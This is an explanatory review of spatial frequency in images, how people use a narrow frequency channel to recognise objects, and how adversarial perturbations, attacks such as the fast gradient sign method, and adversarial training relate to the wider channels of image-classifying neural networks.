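# Spatial frequency and the disagreement between human and machine vision on adversarial images

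## What are spatial frequencies and adversarial images?

Spatial frequency measures how fast brightness varies across an image. A gradual change from bright sky to dark ground has a low spatial frequency, and the weave of a jacket has a high one. Vision scientists use spatial frequency to work out which parts of an image an observer relies on, and engineers use it to describe what a lens, a compression format or a neural network does with an image.

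An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered by computation so that a neural network puts it in the wrong category while people see nothing wrong. The network is an image classifier, a program with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training on labelled photographs tunes these weights until the program labels most photographs correctly. In the best-known example, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda changes the network's answer to "gibbon". The added pattern is also an image, so it has its own spatial frequencies. Researchers can therefore compare the pattern, the network and human observers by spatial frequency, and test whether the network responds to detail that people do not use.

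### Images as sums of gratings

Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, gives a small example of how frequencies can describe an image in place of pixels. A row of 18 pixels can be written as 18 brightness values, or as a sum of 9 sine waves and 9 cosine waves, each with its own strength. Both descriptions use 18 numbers, and no information is lost.

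A photograph works the same way in two dimensions. Its building blocks are sinusoidal gratings, patterns of soft light and dark stripes, each with a frequency and an orientation. The Fourier transform is the calculation that finds how much of each grating an image contains. For a grayscale image I, N pixels wide and M pixels high, Gladilin and Eils (2015), in *On the role of spatial phase and phase correlation in vision*, write it as

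F(u, v) = (1/MN) · Σ I(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux/N + vy/M)),

where the sum runs over all pixels and u and v count the cycles across and down the image. Each F(u, v) is a complex number and so holds two facts about one grating. Its length is the amplitude, which sets the contrast of the stripes. Its angle is the phase, which fixes where the light stripes fall. For a square image the grating's frequency, whatever its orientation, is √(u² + v²). An inverse transform adds the gratings up again and returns the original pixels.

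Phase carries most of what people recognise in an image. In *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, Oppenheim and Lim (1981) swapped the phases of two photographs while keeping their amplitudes, and each result looked like the photograph that had supplied its phases. This happens because an edge appears where gratings of many frequencies line up, and phase determines where they line up. When Pipitone and DiMattina (2020) scrambled the phases of photographs in *Object Clusters or Spectral Energy?*, the pictures kept their frequency content but no longer showed recognisable objects. Highly regular repeating patterns are an exception, because their structure is mainly in the amplitudes, according to *Different symmetries, different mechanisms*, a study of symmetry perception. A plot of an adversarial perturbation's energy against frequency leaves out phase, so two perturbations with the same spectrum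 can look quite different.

### Units, and where the energy lies

Spatial frequency can be measured in cycles per image, the number of light-dark repetitions across the whole picture, or in cycles per degree, the number per degree of visual angle. Only cycles per degree depends on how large the picture looks to the viewer, and it roughly doubles when the viewing distance doubles. An octave is a doubling of frequency.

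In an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for networks, a grating of 28 cycles per image has a period of 224/28 = 8 pixels, and one of 56 cycles per image has a period of 4 pixels. The band between these two frequencies is one octave wide. If the image spans 5 degrees of the viewer's visual field, the same band runs from 28/5 = 5.6 to 56/5 = 11.2 cycles per degree.

This conversion is easy to forget, and forgetting it can be badly misleading. Vision experiments often define high frequencies as those above 6 cycles per degree. That cutoff is 30 cycles per image for the 5-degree image, but it was 180 in *Interaction between central and peripheral vision*, which used much larger pictures. A 224-pixel image cannot hold a grating that fine. A network has no viewing distance, so a comparison between people and networks has to use cycles per image and state how large the picture looked to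 the people.

Natural images hold most of their energy at low frequencies. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface and have similar brightness, so fine stripes have little contrast. *Nature in motion*, a study of how human vision is tuned to natural scenes, reports that amplitude falls with frequency f roughly as 1/f^α, with α between 0.8 and 1.6 and about 1.2 on average. Energy is amplitude squared, so when α is 1, a grating has a quarter of the energy of one an octave lower, at half the frequency. Each octave also contains four times as many gratings as the one below it, so every octave holds the same total energy. *A higher order visual neuron tuned to the spatial amplitude spectra* describes this property as scale invariance. In a 224-pixel image, the gratings below 28 cycles per image are only about a sixteenth of those up to 112, the highest frequency that can run straight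 across the pixels. By this arithmetic, they hold about 70 percent of the energy when α is 1 and nearly 90 percent when it is 1.2.

### What filters do to a photograph

A filter takes the Fourier transform of an image, multiplies each amplitude by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the frequency, leaves the phases unchanged, and transforms the result back into an image. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies, so the buildings and road in a street scene become blurred masses and the lettering on the signs disappears. A high-pass filter keeps the high frequencies, which removes the broad shading and leaves thin outlines and fine texture on an even grey. A band-pass filter keeps the frequencies between two limits, such as 28 to 56 cycles per image, and leaves contours of medium thickness without the broad shading or the finest texture.

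Details of the filtering can decide the outcome of an experiment, as Perfetto, Wilder and Walther (2020) showed in *Effects of Spatial Frequency Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images*. High-pass filtering removes most of a picture's energy, which leaves the picture faint. Their 21 participants saw scenes for 53 milliseconds each and sorted them into six categories. When the experimenters did not adjust the contrast after filtering, participants correctly sorted 17.3 percent of the high-pass pictures, which is about chance, and 48.6 percent of the low-pass ones. When the experimenters equalised the contrast, participants correctly sorted 53.9 percent of the high-pass pictures and 52.3 percent of the low-pass ones.

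The sharpness of the cutoff also matters. A filter that cuts off abruptly at one frequency produces ripples across the image, while a very gradual one lets unwanted frequencies through. In Perfetto and colleagues' second experiment, low-pass pictures were easier to recognise with the abrupt filter, and high-pass pictures were easier with the gradual one. With the Butterworth filter, a common compromise, recognition did not differ between low-pass and high-pass pictures. Their first experiment also used the second-order Butterworth filter, whose low-pass form passes half the amplitude at the cutoff and one seventeenth an octave above it.

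### The first adversarial images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect and named the altered pictures "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it a label they had chosen. Finding the exact minimum is too hard, so they used a standard optimisation routine to keep both the size of the change and the network's loss small. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the chosen label, and it falls towards zero as the probability the network gives that label approaches one. They found a barely visible change that worked for every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, labelled a set of altered pictures as ostriches. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is less than 2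 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

Random noise did far less damage than computed changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, but computed changes averaging 0.065 made it misclassify every digit. Digits altered to fool this network also fooled a 100-unit network 20.3 percent of the time. So the direction of a change matters much more than its size, and different networks share some of the harmful directions.

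Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation of adversarial images. An artificial neuron multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If every value shifts by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every shift raises the total. With n values and weights of average size m, the total rises by εmn. A 224 by 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, so an ε of 4/255 raises the total by about 2,360 times the average size of a weight. Shifts with random signs mostly cancel, and for weights of equal size they would typically change the total by nearly 400 times less. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

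### How an attack works

An attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower it. An adversarial perturbation is the δ that maximises L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and ε the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed.

Goodfellow and colleagues solved this approximately with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss for the correct label. Backpropagation, the same calculation that training uses, then gives the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The attacker adds ε to each value in the first case and subtracts ε in the second:

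x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

An ε of 0.007 was enough to make the network misclassify the panda. On MNIST, a much larger ε of 0.25 still left the digits legible, but one network misclassified 89.4 percent of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. The success of such a crude method is decent evidence for the linear account.

Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead of one. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient, takes a small step that increases the loss, and projects the perturbation back inside the budget if it has gone outside. These steps repeat until the loss stops rising. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together.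 They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. Their experiments could not rule out rare perturbations with higher loss that gradient-based methods fail to find.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker raises the loss for the correct label and accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the attacker then lowers the loss for the chosen label by subtracting the gradient step instead of adding it.

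Everything so far assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker can read the network's weights and compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and must either query the network and observe its outputs, or compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope it also works on the target. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) point out in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* that any attack on a person is black-box, since nobody can compute gradients through a human visual system. To make the comparison with people fair, they therefore tested their perturbations on a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start.

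### How large is a small change?

The size of a change to an image is commonly measured in two ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) limits the L-infinity norm to 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and to 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories.

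A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and converting between its L-infinity and L2 norms uses the square root of that number, about 388. If every value changes by the full 4/255, the L2 norm is 388 × 4/255, or about 6.1, the maximum possible within that L-infinity budget. An L2 norm of 30 spread evenly changes each value by 30/388, or about 20/255. But an L2 budget does not require an even spread, so a perturbation with the same norm could instead turn 300 pixels from black to white, a patch of about 17 by 17. Gaziv and colleagues report that 388 is the greatest possible L2 distance between two images of this size, that two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and that people's recognition holds up against random perturbations of up to about 30.

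Neither norm measures spatial frequency. A coarse blotch of shading and a fine speckle can have the same norms, even though a viewer may notice only one of them.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is to attack the network during training. At each step, the trainer perturbs a batch of images to raise the current network's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images under their original labels. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as a min-max problem, which is to find the weights that minimise the average loss after an attacker has made the loss on each image as large as the budget allows. Networks trained this way are called robust, and those trained without the attack are called standard.

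Goodfellow and colleagues' early version of adversarial training cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86 and 91 percent, which fits the finding that a perturbation's direction matters more than its size. Mądry and colleagues' best networks kept 89 percent accuracy on MNIST and 46 percent on CIFAR-10 against the stronger, many-step attack. Calling a network "robust" therefore means little without stating the norm and the budget used in training.

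### The puzzle

A person and a well-trained network usually give an ordinary photograph the same label. But changing each pixel value in a photograph of an animal by a few steps out of 255, in the right direction, may make a standard network identify a different animal with high confidence. A person still sees the original animal and often cannot tell the two pictures apart. Yet the perturbation reaches the eye too, and the argument that many small changes add up should, on the face of it, also apply to an eye with millions of receptors. Gaziv and colleagues describe the prevailing assumption that human perception is stable, so no perturbation this small, whatever its direction, should change what a person sees. Many researchers have concluded that such networks are at best incomplete models of human vision. The effect persists after more than a decade of work, and *Most Convolutional Networks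 Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still treats it as a problem for theory. What does the network respond to in these pictures that the person does not?

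## Which spatial frequencies do people use to recognise objects?

People can see a much wider range of spatial frequencies than they use to name an object. Experimenters measure the visible range by finding the faintest grating a person can detect at each frequency. They determine which frequencies people use for recognition by interfering with one band at a time and counting the mistakes people make in naming objects.

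### Contrast sensitivity

The contrast of a grating is the difference between its greatest and least brightness, divided by twice the average. It runs from 0 for plain grey to 1 for stripes that go down to black. The threshold is the lowest contrast at which a person can see the stripes, and contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold. Someone with a threshold of 0.005 at a given frequency has a sensitivity of 200 at that frequency. The contrast sensitivity function is a plot of sensitivity against frequency.

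Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier analysis to the visibility of gratings*, measured their own contrast sensitivity by adjusting gratings on a screen until the stripes were barely visible. In a patch 2 degrees wide, sensitivity peaked at 4 cycles per degree and fell at lower and higher frequencies. Coarse gratings were easier to see in a patch 10 degrees wide, which has room for more stripes. Dim light lowered the whole curve and moved it towards coarser frequencies. Infants' curves are also lower than adults' and end at coarser frequencies.

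### Separate filters for separate frequencies

Campbell and Robson also wanted to know whether the visual system handles all frequencies together or splits them up. They compared soft-edged sine-wave gratings with square-wave gratings, whose stripes have hard edges. A square wave is a sum of sine waves. The largest component, the fundamental, has the same frequency as the square wave and 4/π (about 1.273) times its contrast. The other components, called harmonics, have 3, 5, 7 and so on times the fundamental's frequency, and 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on of its amplitude.

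If only the fundamental matters for detection, people should be 1.273 times as sensitive to a square wave as to a sine wave of the same frequency. For gratings between 1 and 35 cycles per degree, Campbell's measured ratio was 1.280. In a second experiment, the screen alternated between a square wave and a sine wave that matched its fundamental, and the viewer raised the contrast of both until they looked different. They began to look different when the square wave's third harmonic reached the contrast at which it would have been visible alone. At 8 cycles per degree, the square wave's hard edges looked soft until the contrast was about 40 times the detection threshold.

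A single broad filter does not explain these results well. Campbell and Robson calculated that if all frequencies passed through one filter and the viewer responded to the peak of its output, the harmonics should have affected detection more than they did. They proposed instead that the visual system has many filters working in parallel, each with its own preferred frequency and threshold. On this account, the contrast sensitivity function is the outline of all the filters' sensitivity curves. They could not determine the width of the filters precisely, but their data suggested that each filter is much less sensitive at three times its preferred frequency, or at a third of it.

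### Finding a channel with noise

A person could use all of their visual filters to recognise an object, or only a few. The band of spatial frequencies that someone relies on for a task is called a channel, and critical-band masking is a way to find it. Harvey Fletcher developed the method to study hearing. Noise hides a tone only if some of it is close to the tone in pitch, so an experimenter can map an auditory filter by changing the frequencies in the noise and measuring how well people hear the tone. With pictures, the experimenter adds visual noise in one band of spatial frequencies. If recognition gets worse, the person was relying on that band.

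Solomon and Pelli (1994), in *The visual filter mediating letter identification*, applied the method to letters. People seemed to use only a band about 2 octaves wide, although letters contain useful information at many frequencies. Chung, Legge and Tjan (2002), in *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision*, report that most estimates of the band's centre fall between 1 and 3 cycles per letter. That is about the scale of the strokes, since a letter on a standard eye chart is five stroke-widths high, or 2.5 cycles of stroke and gap. In 2002, Majaj, Pelli and two colleagues tested several fonts and alphabets and measured a band 1.6 ± 0.7 octaves wide.

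### The same test with photographs

Letters resemble one another much more than dogs, ovens and bicycles do, so recognising objects in photographs might well require a wider channel. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested this with 14 people and gave the same task to 76 neural networks.

They took 1,100 photographs from ImageNet in 16 everyday categories, such as bear, boat, chair and knife. They cropped each one to 224 by 224 pixels, converted it to greyscale and reduced its contrast to 20 percent of the original. The low contrast left room to add strong noise without pushing pixels past black or white.

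The noise came in seven bands, each an octave wide, labelled 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. It had four strengths, with standard deviations of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16. With the noise-free pictures, this made 29 conditions, and each noisy condition had about 31 pictures. The participants, recruited online, looked at each picture for as long as they liked and clicked one of 16 category buttons. They did 50 practice trials with feedback, then 1,050 trials without feedback.

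For each band, the experimenters found the threshold, the noise strength at which accuracy dropped to 50 percent (guessing would give about 6 percent). A low threshold means that even weak noise in the band impairs recognition, so the band is important for recognising objects. The participants' results differed so little that the experimenters averaged them.

Noise impaired object recognition most in the bands at 28 and 56 cycles per image. People tolerated much more noise at lower and higher frequencies.

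The energy of the photographs does not explain this pattern. The noise had the same power in every band, and natural images have roughly equal energy in every octave, or somewhat less in the higher ones. If energy alone determined the harm, noise at 112 cycles per image would have done at least as much harm as noise at 56.

### Measuring the width

Subramanian and colleagues summarised the thresholds with a bell curve:

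f(x) = A · e^(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)).

Here x is the number of octaves above 1.75 cycles per image, so the seven bands lie at x = 0, 1, …, 6. A is the height of the peak, μ is its position and σ is its spread.

The height f(x) rises by 1 each time the noise that people can tolerate halves. A band scores 0 if accuracy stayed above 50 percent even in the strongest noise. It scores 1 if the threshold was 0.16, 2 if 0.08, 3 if 0.04 and 4 if 0.02.

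The bandwidth is the distance between the two points where the curve has half its peak height. Each point lies σ√(ln 4) octaves from the centre, so

bandwidth = 2σ√(ln 4).

The human curve had A = 4.00, μ = 4.50 and σ = 0.42. This gives a bandwidth of about one octave (2 × 0.42 × 1.18) and a centre of 39.6 cycles per image (1.75 × 2^4.5).

A curve with a bandwidth of W octaves falls to 2^(−(2d/W)²) of its peak height at d octaves from its centre. A curve one octave wide falls to 1/2 of its peak height at half an octave from the centre and to 1/16 at one octave.

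The human curve falls from 4 halvings at the centre to 0.25 one octave away, so people should tolerate 2^3.75, or about 13 times, as much noise there as at the centre. The second value is 1/16 of the first, but that does not mean the noise is 1/16 as harmful, because the values count halvings. The estimate of 13 is an extrapolation, because it implies a threshold of about 0.27 and the strongest noise tested was 0.16.

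### Is the channel really one octave wide?

The data do not establish that the bandwidth is exactly one octave. The fitted curve has a height of about 2 at 28 and 56 cycles per image, and almost 0 at the other five bands. Its peak of 4 lies between those two bands, at a frequency where the experimenters did not centre any noise. The curve's bandwidth is one octave because it reaches half its peak at 28 and 56 cycles per image, which are one octave apart. A curve with a peak of 3 and a width of 1.3 octaves would pass through the same two points and still be close to 0 at the others. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted a curve to each person separately, the average width was 1.43 octaves, with a standard deviation of 0.54.

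The noise bands were each an octave wide, which limits how precisely a channel can be measured with them. Their position is also a little uncertain, because the paper describes the finest noise as centred on 112 cycles per image in one place and as lying between 112 and 224 in another. In a picture 224 pixels wide, gratings that run straight across cannot exceed 112 cycles, so the bands may lie somewhat lower than their labels suggest.

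Viewing distance is a more serious problem. The participants used their own computers, so nobody knows how large the pictures looked to them. The centre of the channel, 39.6 cycles per image, is about 8 cycles per degree if the picture is 5 degrees wide and 4 if it is 10 degrees wide. Contrast sensitivity is near its peak at 4 cycles per degree and considerably lower at 8.

In *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes*, Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with controlled sizes. Seven people saw 1,050 photographs for 200 milliseconds each, through a square window 3, 6 or 12 degrees wide. The channel was about 1.5 octaves wide. So the channel for objects does seem to be narrow, but its width is better described as one to one and a half octaves than as one octave.

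### Masking a band and removing it

An experimenter can also remove frequencies from the picture itself and test whether people still recognise it. This method often doesn't reveal the same channel as masking does.

*Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification* (Hall, Wang and colleagues, 2014) used both methods on the same three people, who were also its authors. The estimated channel was about 0.7 octaves wide for filtered letters on a plain background, about 2.0 octaves for intact letters in filtered noise, and 1.1 octaves for filtered letters in unfiltered noise. Estimates this far apart make it hard to test the claim that people use "the same" one-octave channel for letters and for objects.

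The difference may arise because people change which frequencies they use. If noise covers the lower part of a letter's spectrum, a reader can shift to higher frequencies, and if it covers the higher part, to lower ones. The measured channel then looks wider than the band the reader uses at any one moment. Oruç and Landy, in *Letter identification*, looked for such shifts using four levels of masking noise. They found that readers switch when the noise is strong enough, and argued that Majaj and colleagues had missed the effect because their noise was too weak.

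People can also manage without their preferred frequencies. Kwon and Legge (2013), in *Higher contrast requirements for recognizing low pass–filtered letters*, found that people named 80 percent of letters correctly after blurring had removed nearly everything above 0.9 cycles per letter, which is below most estimates of the letter channel's centre. This leaves about as much detail as a grid of 2 by 2 samples. If each sample were black or white, the grid could distinguish at most 16 patterns, fewer than the 26 letters the readers were choosing among. Perfetto and colleagues' participants did about equally well on low-pass and high-pass photographs of scenes once the contrast was equal.

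Masking shows which frequencies people rely on when the whole picture is available, while filtering shows which ones are enough for them to recognise an object. Masking is closer to what happens in adversarial images, because an attacker also adds a pattern and leaves the original picture in place. The comparison is imperfect because the noise in masking experiments is random and usually easy to see, whereas an adversarial perturbation is faint and computed for a particular network.

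### Object size or retinal size?

Moving a picture closer lowers its frequencies in cycles per degree but not in cycles per image. If people relied on a fixed set of filters in the eye and brain, their channel would stay the same in cycles per degree, so doubling the size of the picture would double the channel's frequency in cycles per image. If they relied instead on a fixed level of detail in the object, the channel would stay the same in cycles per image at every size.

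Early work suggested that recognition depends on spatial frequency measured relative to the object rather than on the retina. Parish and Sperling (1991) found that people read letters most efficiently from frequencies around 1.5 cycles per letter height, and that they were equally efficient over a 32-to-1 range of retinal frequencies.

Later experiments found an answer in between. *Letter identification is not scale invariant!* reports masking experiments with letters from 0.07 to 10 degrees in size, in several fonts and alphabets. The channel's frequency grew only as the 2/3 power of the letters' line frequency, which measures how closely their strokes are packed on the retina. When a letter doubles in size, its line frequency halves, and the channel's frequency in cycles per degree falls by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. In cycles per letter, the channel's frequency rises by a factor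 of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, so people identify larger letters using finer detail relative to the letter's size.

Yancy and colleagues found the same 2/3 power for photographs. By this rule, enlarging a picture from 3 to 12 degrees raises the channel's frequency by a factor of about 1.6 in cycles per image, whereas a channel fixed on the retina would rise by a factor of 4. Comparisons with networks can therefore tolerate some uncertainty about viewing distance, because an error of a factor of two in image size moves the estimated human channel by only a third of an octave.

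The rule is approximate. In Hall and colleagues' experiment with filtered noise, an eightfold increase in letter size raised the channel from 2.3 to 6.2 cycles per letter, whereas the 2/3 power predicts a doubling.

Chung and colleagues proposed that the channel shifts because it depends on both which frequencies distinguish one letter from another and how sensitive the person is to each of them. A small letter's fine detail falls at retinal frequencies that people see poorly, so they use its coarser parts.

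Oruç and Landy tested this idea with an ideal observer, a program that makes the best possible use of the information in a picture. On its own, the program used the same frequencies in letters of every size. When they gave it a human-like contrast sensitivity function, the frequencies it used shifted with letter size, as people's did. They then added noise at all frequencies to flatten the sensitivity curve, which stopped the shift in the ideal observer but not in people. They explain this as a long-term adaptation to people's own sensitivity, which persists even when it no longer helps.

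The best spatial frequencies for recognising faces are less settled. Published estimates run from 3 to 16 cycles per face width, a range of more than two octaves. Kwon and Legge (2011), in *Spatial frequency cutoff requirements for pattern recognition in central and peripheral vision*, suggest that differences in method may explain this range, such as the type of filter or whether the faces had hair. Oruç and Barton (2010), in *Critical frequencies in the perception of letters, faces, and novel shapes*, report that face recognition is scale invariant only to a limited degree.

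### Switching between coarse and fine

Hybrid images make it easy to experience a change of scale. *Hybrid Images* (2006), by Aude Oliva, Antonio Torralba and Philippe Schyns, describes how to make them by adding the low frequencies of one photograph to the high frequencies of another. In a famous example, viewers see Albert Einstein from nearby and Marilyn Monroe from across the room.

Contrast sensitivity explains the effect of distance. Suppose a picture combines fine detail from one photograph, at around 40 cycles per image, with coarse shapes from another, at around 4. When the picture is 10 degrees wide, the fine detail is at 4 cycles per degree, close to peak sensitivity. From ten times as far away, the picture is about 1 degree wide, so the fine detail is at 40 cycles per degree and almost invisible, while the coarse shapes are at 4 cycles per degree, close to the peak.

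People can also switch between spatial frequencies while the picture stays the same size. In earlier experiments, Oliva and Schyns had one group practise on pictures that were meaningful only at coarse scales, and another on pictures that were meaningful only at fine scales. Both groups then saw the same hybrids of two scenes for a fraction of a second. Those who had practised on coarse pictures tended to report the coarse scene, and the others the fine one. So a channel measured in one task doesn't limit which spatial frequencies a person can use in another.

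The frequencies people use also depend on the task. *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies* (Lieber, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites work reporting that telling a dog from a cat depends on lower frequencies than telling two breeds of dog apart. Subramanian and colleagues tested people on 16 broad categories, and might well have found a channel at higher frequencies if they had asked for the breed.

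Lieber and colleagues' own experiments tested how people see texture. They generated pictures with the statistics of natural textures, and noise pictures with the same energy at each frequency but without the natural structure. They could mix the two in any proportion. Three observers, two of them authors, saw three pictures in quick succession and judged whether the middle one matched the first or the last. The researchers looked for the weakest natural structure that an observer could reliably tell from noise.

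Blurring the pictures made the task much harder. On average, sensitivity doubled with each additional octave of fine detail, up to roughly 11 cycles per degree, where the detail became too fine to see. The pictures were 4 degrees wide, so this limit was about 44 cycles per image. Enlarging them to 8 degrees let people use finer detail.

Lieber and colleagues found that people's sensitivity to texture rose with spatial frequency mainly because of the pictures, rather than because people are especially good at processing fine texture. Each octave has room for four times as many independent samples of the texture as the octave below it. Averaging over four times as many samples halves the error, which would double sensitivity. A computer model that directly used the texture statistics improved at the same rate as people did. Human efficiency relative to this model was highest at 28 cycles per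 image, where it was 26.5 percent, and fell to 14.2 percent at 113. People were thus somewhat worse at using the finest detail, but they did use it, at frequencies where noise had hardly affected their ability to name objects.

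## Which spatial frequencies do neural networks use?

People name objects mostly from a band of spatial frequencies 1 to 1.5 octaves wide, although they can see much coarser and finer detail. A neural network has no such restriction, because it receives every pixel at full sharpness and training strengthens its response to any pattern that helps predict the label, whatever the pattern's frequency. To find out which frequencies a network uses, researchers add noise to one band at a time (masking), remove bands from the image (filtering), or attack the network and measure the frequencies in the perturbation.

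### Masking, filtering and attacking

Masking works the same way on a network as on a person. It shows which spatial frequency bands are vulnerable to interference when the rest of the image is intact.

Filtering only the test pictures measures how well a network trained on unfiltered pictures can recognise objects from the frequencies that remain. Filtering the training pictures too lets the network adapt to those frequencies, so its accuracy shows how much information they contain about the label.

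Researchers can use attacks to measure which frequencies a network is most sensitive to, because an attacker with a limited budget does the most damage by changing those frequencies. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* to study a set of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. They computed perturbations with a budget of 4/255, kept the successful ones, and added up the energy at each frequency over all orientations. In every network, the energy was low at the coarsest frequencies and rose towards the finest.

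Part of that rise occurs because each octave has four times as many gratings as the one below it, so the energy per octave would rise even if the perturbation had equal energy in every grating. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) warn in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that the spectrum also depends on how the attacker constructs the perturbation.

A single artificial neuron shows why the three measurements can disagree. Its weighted sum of pixel values is also a weighted sum of gratings. Leaving phase aside,

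output = Σ w(f) · x(f),

where x(f) is the strength of a grating in the picture and w(f) is the neuron's weight for it. Noise of strength n(f) changes the output by w(f) · n(f), while filtering out the grating changes it by w(f) · x(f). The most damaging perturbation with a given L2 norm is proportional to w(f), so its energy is proportional to w(f)².

Natural images have little energy at high frequencies, so x(f) is small there. A neuron with a large weight on a fine grating is sensitive to noise and attacks at that frequency, but its response to a natural image barely changes when a filter removes that frequency. The same reasoning should roughly hold for deep networks.

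### Masking results for 76 networks

Subramanian and colleagues gave 76 networks the same noisy pictures they had shown to people. They had started with 88 networks but dropped 12 that could not reach 50 percent accuracy on the low-contrast grey pictures even without noise. The networks output a probability for each of ImageNet's 1,000 narrow categories. The researchers averaged these probabilities within each of the 16 broad categories and took the category with the highest average as the network's answer.

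They report network bandwidths from 2.30 to 5.98 octaves, compared with 1.00 for people. They say the narrowest is ViT-B, a vision transformer, which is a network that cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another. But in their table of fitted curves, ViT-B has a σ of 1.49, which makes it 3.5 octaves wide. The lowest σ, 0.97, belongs to Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a very large convolutional network.

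The upper end of the range is uncertain too. The network they name as the widest, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, is also among the 12 they list as dropped, and some curves in the table are wider than 5.98 octaves. The main finding holds despite these discrepancies. Every network's curve in the table is more than twice as wide as the human one, and most are between three and five octaves wide.

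The networks' channels differ from the human channel much more in width than in position. The networks' channels are centred between about 24 and 56 cycles per image, and the human channel is centred at 39.6. The ordinary ResNet-50, a convolutional network that researchers often use as a reference, has a channel centred at 39.3 cycles per image with a bandwidth of 4.0 octaves.

A curve 2.30 octaves wide is still at 59 percent of its peak height one octave from the centre (2^(−(2/2.30)²)), while the human curve is at about 6 percent.

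| Observer | Bandwidth (octaves) | Height kept one octave from the centre | Height kept two octaves from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, averaged data | 1.00 | 6% | almost 0% |
| People, later test with controlled picture sizes | about 1.5 | 29% | 1% |
| Narrowest network | 2.30 | 59% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.0 | 84% | 50% |
| Widest network reported | 5.98 | 93% | 73% |

If the second row is right and the human channel is 1.5 octaves wide, people and the narrowest network differ by a factor of two at one octave from the centre, rather than nearly ten. The gap between people and a typical network is still large.

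The heights count halvings of the noise an observer can tolerate, so they can be converted into noise strengths. According to its fitted curve, ResNet-50 drops to 50 percent accuracy when the noise at 112 cycles per image has a standard deviation of about 0.06. People stayed above 50 percent in that band even at 0.16, the strongest noise in the experiment. The same is true at 14 cycles per image, on the other side of the human channel.

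### How good is the measurement?

ResNet-50 also tolerates less noise than people do inside the human channel, about 0.03 against 0.08 at 28 cycles per image. An observer that is worse with every kind of noise will score higher in all the bands, including those where people score 0, which makes its fitted curve look wider. So some of the extra width may reflect a general weakness against noise.

The scores are also coarse, with only five levels, and many networks ended up with identical curves. The curves for ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101, for example, have the same height, centre and width to two decimal places.

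Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, criticise the test for using only about 30 pictures per condition. With 31 pictures, an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of 9 percentage points, which is enough to move a threshold by a whole level. They also object to the fixed 50 percent criterion because it penalises networks that do poorly on low-contrast pictures even without noise. Their version uses all of ImageNet's validation pictures and all 1,000 categories, and measures each network's accuracy relative to its accuracy without noise. They applied it to 48 networks that shared the ResNet-50 design but were trained differently, so that differences in design could not affect the results.

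### What can a network learn from detail that people barely see?

Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on severely filtered ImageNet pictures. A network given only the high frequencies labelled more than 50 percent of the pictures correctly, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing among 1,000 categories. The remaining detail was so faint that the researchers had to amplify it to show it in print. A network given only the low frequencies still labelled more than 30 percent correctly, though the pictures looked like blobs of colour.

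A milder filter kept only gratings with at most 22 cycles across the picture and 22 cycles down it, which removed nearly all of the human channel. A ResNet-50 with this filter in front of it reached 70.8 percent accuracy, compared with 76.2 percent without it. A network can therefore do well without the frequencies people rely on most. Information about the label is evidently spread over the whole spectrum, and different bands carry much of the same information.

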